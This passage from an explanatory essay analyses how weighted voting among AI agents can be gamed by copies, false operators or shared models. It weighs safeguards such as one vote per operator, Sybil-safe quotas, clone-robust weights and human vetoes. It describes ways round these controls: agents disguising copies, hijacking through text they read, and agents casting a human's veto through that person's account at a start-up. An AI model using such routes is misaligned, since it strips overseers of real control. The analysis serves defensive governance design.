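Under the central system, C was effectively a dictator, and the agents' 42 complaints about its crimes all failed. Under the shared record, any action by C's agents needed approval from both A and B. C had no say, which made it a dummy in decisions about its own agents. Its fourth agent didn't help, because each organisation counted once.

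Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes followed from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software followed its rules. The agents' reactions were less predictable. Members of A and B kept complaining, filing 3 complaints on the first day under the cheating host and 24 on the second. But as in the fishery, the agents left some of their formal power unused. No agent ever proposed removing a member of C, although the town's rules allowed it.

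Punishment also had little effect on the worst offender. In an earlier experiment in the same town, one agent, whose profile told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. The expected penalty was also smaller than the reward for a crime such as intimidation, which earned 80 points. A proven report deducted 210 points, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the average penalty was at most about 69 points. Expulsion, which DeepMind's juries used, doesn't depend on the offender caring about the punishment.

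Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record. They reduced this conflict of interest by registering their plans in advance and publishing their code and data, but the tests still left out some obvious attacks. In the tests, C never blocked harmless actions by A and B, although one refusal was enough to do so under the shared record, and no two organisations cheated together. If B had joined C in lying, the two could probably have convicted A's agents of invented crimes, because the accused agent's organisation has no say in the verdict. A could still have blocked real crimes by members of B or C.

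### AI and shareholder votes

Shareholders' votes already differ greatly in weight, and AI is starting to influence how investors cast them. Investment funds often take voting advice from firms called proxy advisers. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm moved away from outside advisers and towards an in-house AI platform to help with its votes at US companies. AI voters have also cast token-weighted votes in Arbitrum DAO through Event Horizon's pool.

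If several funds rely on the same model, they may become a bloc without agreeing to act together. Suppose five funds hold 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% of a company's votes, and 80 other shareholders hold 1% each. If everyone votes by coin toss, the largest fund has a 70% chance of being on the winning side, by Leech's formula. If all five funds instead follow one model's recommendation while the others still toss coins, the funds cast 20% of the votes together and win about 99% of the time. They can do this without buying any more shares, and ownership records would not show the bloc.

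If the funds follow the advice without reviewing it, whoever controls the model could direct a fifth of the votes. Import AI (2026) quotes a similar concern that AI delegates in politics would depend on infrastructure "owned and operated by a small number of private companies".

People outside the funds could also exploit a shared model. A company that had access to the model and knew the funds' policies could test different wordings of a resolution before the meeting and submit the one the model recommended. This would resemble the deferred exile law in Rehm's experiment, where a change in presentation greatly increased support although the voters' weights stayed the same.

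## Which voting rules limit control by copies?

An operator that gets a vote for each of its copies can deliberately build the kind of bloc that funds can form unintentionally by following the same model. A pool's designer can limit this by changing who gets a vote, how much each vote weighs or how many votes a proposal needs. Each of these changes has a drawback, and most require information about the voters.

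| Rule | What it stops | Main cost | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per operator | Gaining votes by running more agents | Ignores how many agents agree | Which agents share an operator |
| Higher quota | Copies passing what most genuine voters oppose | Copies can block more easily | The largest share of votes that copies could have |
| Unanimity | Copies overriding an objection | Any agent can block everything | Nothing about who runs the agents |
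| Less weight for similar agents | Near-identical copies adding up | Discounts genuine agreement too | How similar the agents are |
| Square-root weights | Nothing completely, but copying gains less | Rewards splitting into several operators | Each operator's size, and whether its agents vote independently |
| Human veto | Agents passing anything alone | Agents can still block | That the veto really is in human hands |

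### One vote per operator

If operators X, Y and Z have one vote each and the majority decides, the game is [2; 1, 1, 1], which gives them the same control as [5; 4, 3, 2]. Two more copies would make X a dictator if every agent had a vote, but with one vote per operator, X has one vote however many agents it runs.

The rule doesn't count how many agents are on each side, so a release can pass when most of them oppose it. Suppose each operator votes as most of its agents prefer. If two of Y's three agents and both of Z's support a release, it passes two votes to one, although the other five agents in the pool oppose it.

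The rule also makes false operators more valuable. If X registers two companies that seem independent, X controls three of the five operators and is a dictator. Z can do the same with two false operators, but would need six copies if every agent had a vote. One vote per operator is therefore a good defence when the pool can verify its operators, but can be worse than one vote per agent when it can't.

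### Can a pool verify its operators?

The computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system without a central authority generally can't stop one party from presenting several identities. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a design in which a person vouches for every program that connects to a service, therefore relies on credentials from national authorities. It also has to limit how many identities each person can hold, or one person could vouch for any number of programs.

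It is hard to find a central authority that everybody in the world trusts, and an authority that asks for sensitive information drives users away. These problems matter little to three companies that already have contracts with one another, but they do matter in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, where nobody governs all the agents.

Verifying agents is harder than verifying operators. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that a credential can prove which model an agent runs and that a trusted operator issued the credential, but not that only one copy is using it. An operator could run hundreds of instances with the same credential and have each one vote. Tying the credential to a protected area of a particular chip makes this more expensive, but the operator can still buy more machines.

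This weakness is mostly harmless if the pool accepts only one vote per operator, because extra instances then add no votes. However, a valid credential doesn't guarantee that the operator controls the vote. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can take over an agent through text the agent reads, while its credential still passes every check.

Many organisations don't yet identify their agents separately. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities. Methods that check for a unique human body don't work for software, so the paper suggests other evidence, such as a model's fingerprint, an operator's statement or a deposit of money.

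*Binding Agent ID* (2025) takes the more practical approach of tying every agent to a verified legal entity. Each false operator then costs something to create, and someone is accountable for it, but one owner may still be able to set up several companies.

Official standards are at an early stage. In a 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards agency NIST asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and a demonstration project is planned.

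### One person, one bot

A state could apply the same principle to its citizens. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each proposed law according to that citizen's views. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on particular questions. The aim is to make direct democracy possible without expecting everyone to read every bill.

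Because the number of votes depends on the number of citizens, nobody gains votes by running more agents. But the proposal doesn't prevent someone from controlling many citizens' agents at once. Suppose one company can redirect 10% of the agents, and their owners' views match those of the population. If the company made all of these agents vote no, it could defeat any measure supported by less than about 55.6% of citizens.

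Lavi recognises that misinformation could sway the agents and that hackers could expose how people voted, but is most concerned that a central body would have to build the system and then give up power to it. Those best placed to introduce "one person, one bot" may therefore have little reason to do so.

### A quota that allows for copies

A designer who can't identify the copies may still be able to estimate how many there are. Suppose copies have at most a share σ of all votes, and a proposal should pass only if most of the genuine votes support it. In the worst case, every copy votes yes. Genuine votes make up 1 − σ of the total, so more than (1 − σ)/2 of all votes must come from genuine supporters. Adding the copies gives the *safe quota*:

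share of votes in favour must be more than σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2

If copies could have 20% of the votes, a proposal must receive more than 60% of all votes to guarantee that most genuine votes are in favour. Even if every copy votes for it, the proposal then has genuine votes worth more than 40% of the total, which is more than half of the genuine 80%.

If the copies oppose the proposal instead, the whole 60% has to come from the genuine 80%, so more than 75% of genuine voters must agree. In general, the share of genuine voters who agree must exceed (1 + σ)/(2(1 − σ)). This threshold reaches 100% when σ is 1/3, and at or above that value the copies can block any proposal.

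| Largest share of copies (σ) | Safe quota | Genuine support needed if all copies oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| 33.3% or more | at least 66.7% | impossible |

The rule comes from research on voting with *Sybils*, or false identities. Shahaf and colleagues defined two goals in 2019. *Safety* means that Sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and *liveness* means that genuine voters can change it despite the Sybils. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) sets out the underlying approach, which treats the status quo as a special option. It also summarises Shahaf and colleagues' result that liveness is possible until Sybils make up a third of the voters.

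*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) describes the safe quota in another way. The designer adds as many imaginary votes for the status quo as there could be Sybils, then uses ordinary majority voting. If all the Sybils vote for change, the imaginary votes cancel them out.

Meir and colleagues also allow for genuine voters who don't vote. In the worst case, all of them oppose the proposal, so the supporters still need more than (1 + σ)/2 of all eligible votes, not just of the votes cast. If absent genuine voters make up a share μ of the total, the remaining genuine voters have 1 − σ − μ. They can pass a proposal without the Sybils' help only if this is more than (1 + σ)/2, which simplifies to:

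3σ + 2μ < 1

With 20% Sybils, absentees must therefore make up less than 20% of all voters. Meir and colleagues proved that no voting rule can achieve both safety and liveness beyond this limit. If the absentees are a random sample of a large genuine population, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, which raises the limit on absentees to 40%.

In the nine-agent pool, a quota of six is safe if at most two agents are false. When both support a proposal, at least four of the seven genuine agents must agree with them. With three false agents, the safe quota would be seven, which the six genuine agents could never reach without a false agent's vote. But a quota of six also gives X a veto if X, Y and Z vote as blocs, so protecting the pool from a few unknown copies can increase the power of a known operator.

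The designer can estimate σ by checking a random sample of voters, without finding every copy. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen voters are false, the estimate is 10% with a standard error of three percentage points. Adding two standard errors gives σ = 16% and a quota of 58%.

An estimate soon goes out of date if copies can keep joining. With nine genuine agents, five copies are enough to exceed a third of the pool. The designer also has to decide what counts as a genuine vote. If only one vote per operator is genuine, six of the original nine votes are already copies, and no quota is both safe and live.

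The safe quota suits decisions where doing nothing is acceptable. It is a poor choice for urgent repairs, because agents with a little over a third of the votes could block a repair and keep a dangerous system running.

### Rules that give no reason to copy

A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Majority voting fails this test because an extra vote can turn a defeat into a tie or a win.

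Vincent Conitzer proved in 2008 that very few voting rules prevent voters from gaining by casting extra votes. His result covers rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and never make a voter worse off for voting. When there are two options and extra votes are free, the best such rule chooses an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise picks one by coin toss. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) points out that the coin toss then decides even a vote of 100 to 1.

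With one vote on each side, equal treatment requires a fair coin toss. If a second yes vote raised the chance of yes above one half, a lone supporter could gain by casting that vote under a false name. To prevent this, the outcome must also be decided by a fair coin toss when the vote is two to one, three to one, and so on.

Conitzer's rules are no more useful with more than two options. With some fixed probability, they choose an option at random. Otherwise, they draw two options at random and choose the one that every voter prefers, or toss a coin between them if the voters disagree.

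A pool that votes on releases can treat yes and no differently, because it can reject a change by default. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) describes an earlier result by Fioravanti and Massó for votes on separate yes-or-no questions. If both outcomes must be possible and voters must never gain by lying or by voting twice, a proposal must pass either with a single yes vote or only with everyone's. In the nine-agent pool, the quota would have to be one or nine.

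A quota of one and a unanimity rule both make copies useless, because a single agent can already pass a release under the first and block one under the second. A designer worried about a single compromised agent may find that power worse than the risk of copying.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that the problem is even harder when decisions affect each other. In their example, a member of a hiring committee would welcome either of two professors but not both. Similarly, two software changes may each be safe alone but conflict when released together. If voters may have any preferences of this kind, no rule can ensure that repeating a vote never helps and that voting never hurts while also meeting three modest requirements. One of these requirements is that the rule uses only each voter's favourite combination.

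### What if extra identities cost something?

Wagman and Conitzer found a much better rule for cases where every extra vote has a cost. Let c be the cost as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If both sides have at least one vote, the larger side wins with probability:

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most c, so its benefit to the voter never exceeds its cost. In a large pool where agents choose sides independently, the lead is usually big enough to make the result certain, so the rule almost always chooses the majority's option.

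This protection fails if agents share the cost of extra votes. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If both supporters of one option cast an extra vote, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer therefore also found the best rule that groups can't exploit. The table applies all three rules to the nine-agent pool.

| Vote | Chance the larger side wins if extra votes are free | If each costs 0.15 | If each costs 0.15 and groups share costs |
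|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 50% | 65% | 54% |
| 6–3 | 50% | 95% | 62% |
| 7–2 | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| 8–1 | 50% | 100% | 89% |
| 9–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The group rule doesn't improve much in large pools. If c is 0.1 and each agent has a one-third to two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, the rule chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time as the pool grows. This case is probably more relevant to AI, because operators can easily share costs among their agents.

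The cost of an extra identity also has to be large compared with the value of winning. If winning is worth $10,000 and an extra identity costs $5, the ratio c is only 0.0005. One side would then need a lead of 1,000 votes to be certain of winning, even when groups can't share costs.

An identity may also cost less than its designer expects. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies systems where each identity requires a resource, such as a phone number, that several identities can share. Suppose a phone number costs $4 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another $1 to set up. A designer might expect 100 accounts to cost $500, but an attacker needs only 20 phone numbers and pays $180, or $1.80 per account. In the previous example, a rule designed for a $5 cost would make each extra vote worth up to $5, so buying votes would be profitable.

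Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues calculated that estimates that assume one phone number per account overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, raised the number of relays allowed at one internet address from two to eight. This reduced the modelled cost of one kind of attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of addresses relative to relays. Limiting how many identities can share a resource raises an attacker's costs without raising the price for an honest participant who needs only one identity.

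*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes that people repeatedly complete tasks in real time to keep their identities active. An operator with 100 false identities would then have to keep paying for human effort, which is harder to share among them, instead of paying once to create the identities.

Another approach is to give new identities very little weight until they earn more, as the *Deliberative Curation* protocol does. An operator can still gain weight by creating many identities. If each newcomer has a hundredth of an established agent's weight, 1,000 newcomers together have as much weight as ten established agents. *Deliberative Curation* therefore recommends charging operators for registration and limiting how fast they can create identities.

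### Giving similar agents less weight

Instead of finding out who runs each agent, a pool could give less weight to agents that resemble one another. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed such weights for combining test results, where many similar tests can unfairly favour one model. They require that:

- every item has some weight
- items in equivalent positions have equal weight, and very similar items have nearly equal weight
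- small changes in the items cause only small changes in their weights
- adding a near-copy of an item barely affects items that are far from it

The designer has to choose a measure of distance between items. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works with any such measure. Applied to a pool of agents, it has four steps:

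1. Choose the distance at which two agents count as unrelated, and call it 1.
2. For a threshold between 0 and 1, link every two agents whose distance is no more than the threshold.
3. Group agents that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other agents. Give every group the same total weight, and divide it equally among the group's members.
4. Repeat this for all thresholds between 0 and 1, and average the results.

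Suppose each operator's agents are identical and different operators' agents are unrelated. The nine agents then form three groups at every threshold. Each operator gets a third of the weight, and adding more identical copies doesn't change that share. Control is the same as with one vote per operator, but no one has to reveal who runs which agent.

Near-copies can gain some weight, but Berriaud and colleagues proved a limit on their total that depends on how different they are from one another, not on how many there are. To get around it, an operator has to make its copies less alike. If every two of X's agents are a distance d apart, they count as separate at thresholds below d and as one group at higher thresholds. With Y and Z unchanged, X's share of the weight is:

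d × m/(m + 2) + (1 − d)/3

Here m is the number of agents X runs.

| Distance between X's agents | X's share with 4 agents | X's share with very many agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% |

Once the distance is above 0.25, X can get a majority by running enough agents. Raising it that far might be easy if the distance depends on writing style, because X could give each agent a different style without changing how it votes. A distance based on past votes would be harder to manipulate, but X's agents could still disagree on unimportant proposals and vote together on the one that matters.

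Such weights also reduce the influence of voters who agree independently. Berriaud and colleagues simulated a news feed of 26 posts, including six similar posts from independent users, and then added 20 near-copies of another post. Their method greatly reduced the influence of the copies, but also reduced that of the six independent users. In a pool of agents that reviews releases, accurate agents vote alike because they are right, so weights based on the distance between agents' votes would reduce the influence of the best reviewers. Comparing the agents' mistakes would be better, but this requires test cases with known answers.

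The weights can also shift control between honest operators. If X and Y happen to use the same model and their seven agents are indistinguishable, those agents form one group and share half of the weight. Z's two agents get the other half. Using a different model therefore makes Z a veto player, because a proposal that needs more than half of the weight can't pass without it.

### Square-root weights

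Penrose's square root rule, which gives the delegate of 400 agents twice the power of the delegate of 100, also reduces the gain from copying. Weighting each delegate by the square root of its number of agents only approximates the rule, because power isn't proportional to weight. For X, Y and Z, the weights would be 2, 1.73 and 1.41, so any two operators would still have a majority. X would need ten agents to outweigh Y and Z together, which means making six copies instead of two.

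Square-root weights reduce what an operator gains from adding copies, but they let it gain weight by splitting its agents across several registrations. If X registers as three separate operators with two, one and one agents, their combined weight is 1.41 + 1 + 1 = 3.41. Y and Z have only 3.15 between them, so X becomes a dictator without adding any agents. Square-root weights therefore require verified operators as much as one vote per operator does.

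Square-root weights also lose their justification when members of a group vote alike, because the square-root rule assumes that each member votes by an independent coin toss. Under Straffin's homogeneity assumption, an agent is pivotal within its group about 1% of the time in a group of 100 and 0.25% in a group of 400. For agents in both groups to have equal influence, the larger group should therefore have four times the power of the smaller one, rather than twice as much. Gelman and colleagues found a pattern close to this in real elections.

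By contrast, if an operator's 400 agents are perfect copies that always vote the same way, there is no reason to give the operator more weight than if it ran one agent. Their internal vote never ties, and the other 399 agents add no information or separate opinion to the first. 400 people with similar interests and 400 copies of one agent call for very different weights, but a designer who sees only that a group votes alike can't tell which it contains.

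### A human veto

If every release also needs a human's approval, [5; 4, 3, 2] becomes [14; 4, 3, 2, 9], where the last weight is the human's. The three operators have nine votes together, so they can't pass anything without the human. The human needs at least two operators, since even X, the operator with the most votes, brings the human's total to only 13. Here are Coleman's measures for X and the human when everyone votes by coin toss.

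| Measure | X without the veto | X with the veto | The human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to pass | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Power to block | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Raw Penrose–Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The veto cuts X's power to pass a proposal by two-thirds but leaves its power to block one unchanged. If X makes two copies and so gains a majority of the agents, the veto stops it from becoming a dictator. A proposal then passes if and only if X and the human both support it, so Y and Z are dummies.

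The arithmetic assumes that the human examines each proposal. If X controls the agents' vote and passes ten harmful changes, and the human has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the probability that at least one gets through is 89%. A human who reviews only what the pool has approved will also never see the proposals it blocked.

The human's vote also needs protection from false identities, because a veto that an agent can cast through a person's account is just another agent's vote. At the start-up Manji studied, agents gave approvals this way.

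A designer can prevent agents from blocking urgent action by using different rules for different decisions. A release might need approval from both the pool and the human, while the human could withdraw a release or shut down a system without the pool's approval. X could still copy itself to block every new release, including a repair, but it couldn't keep a harmful release running.
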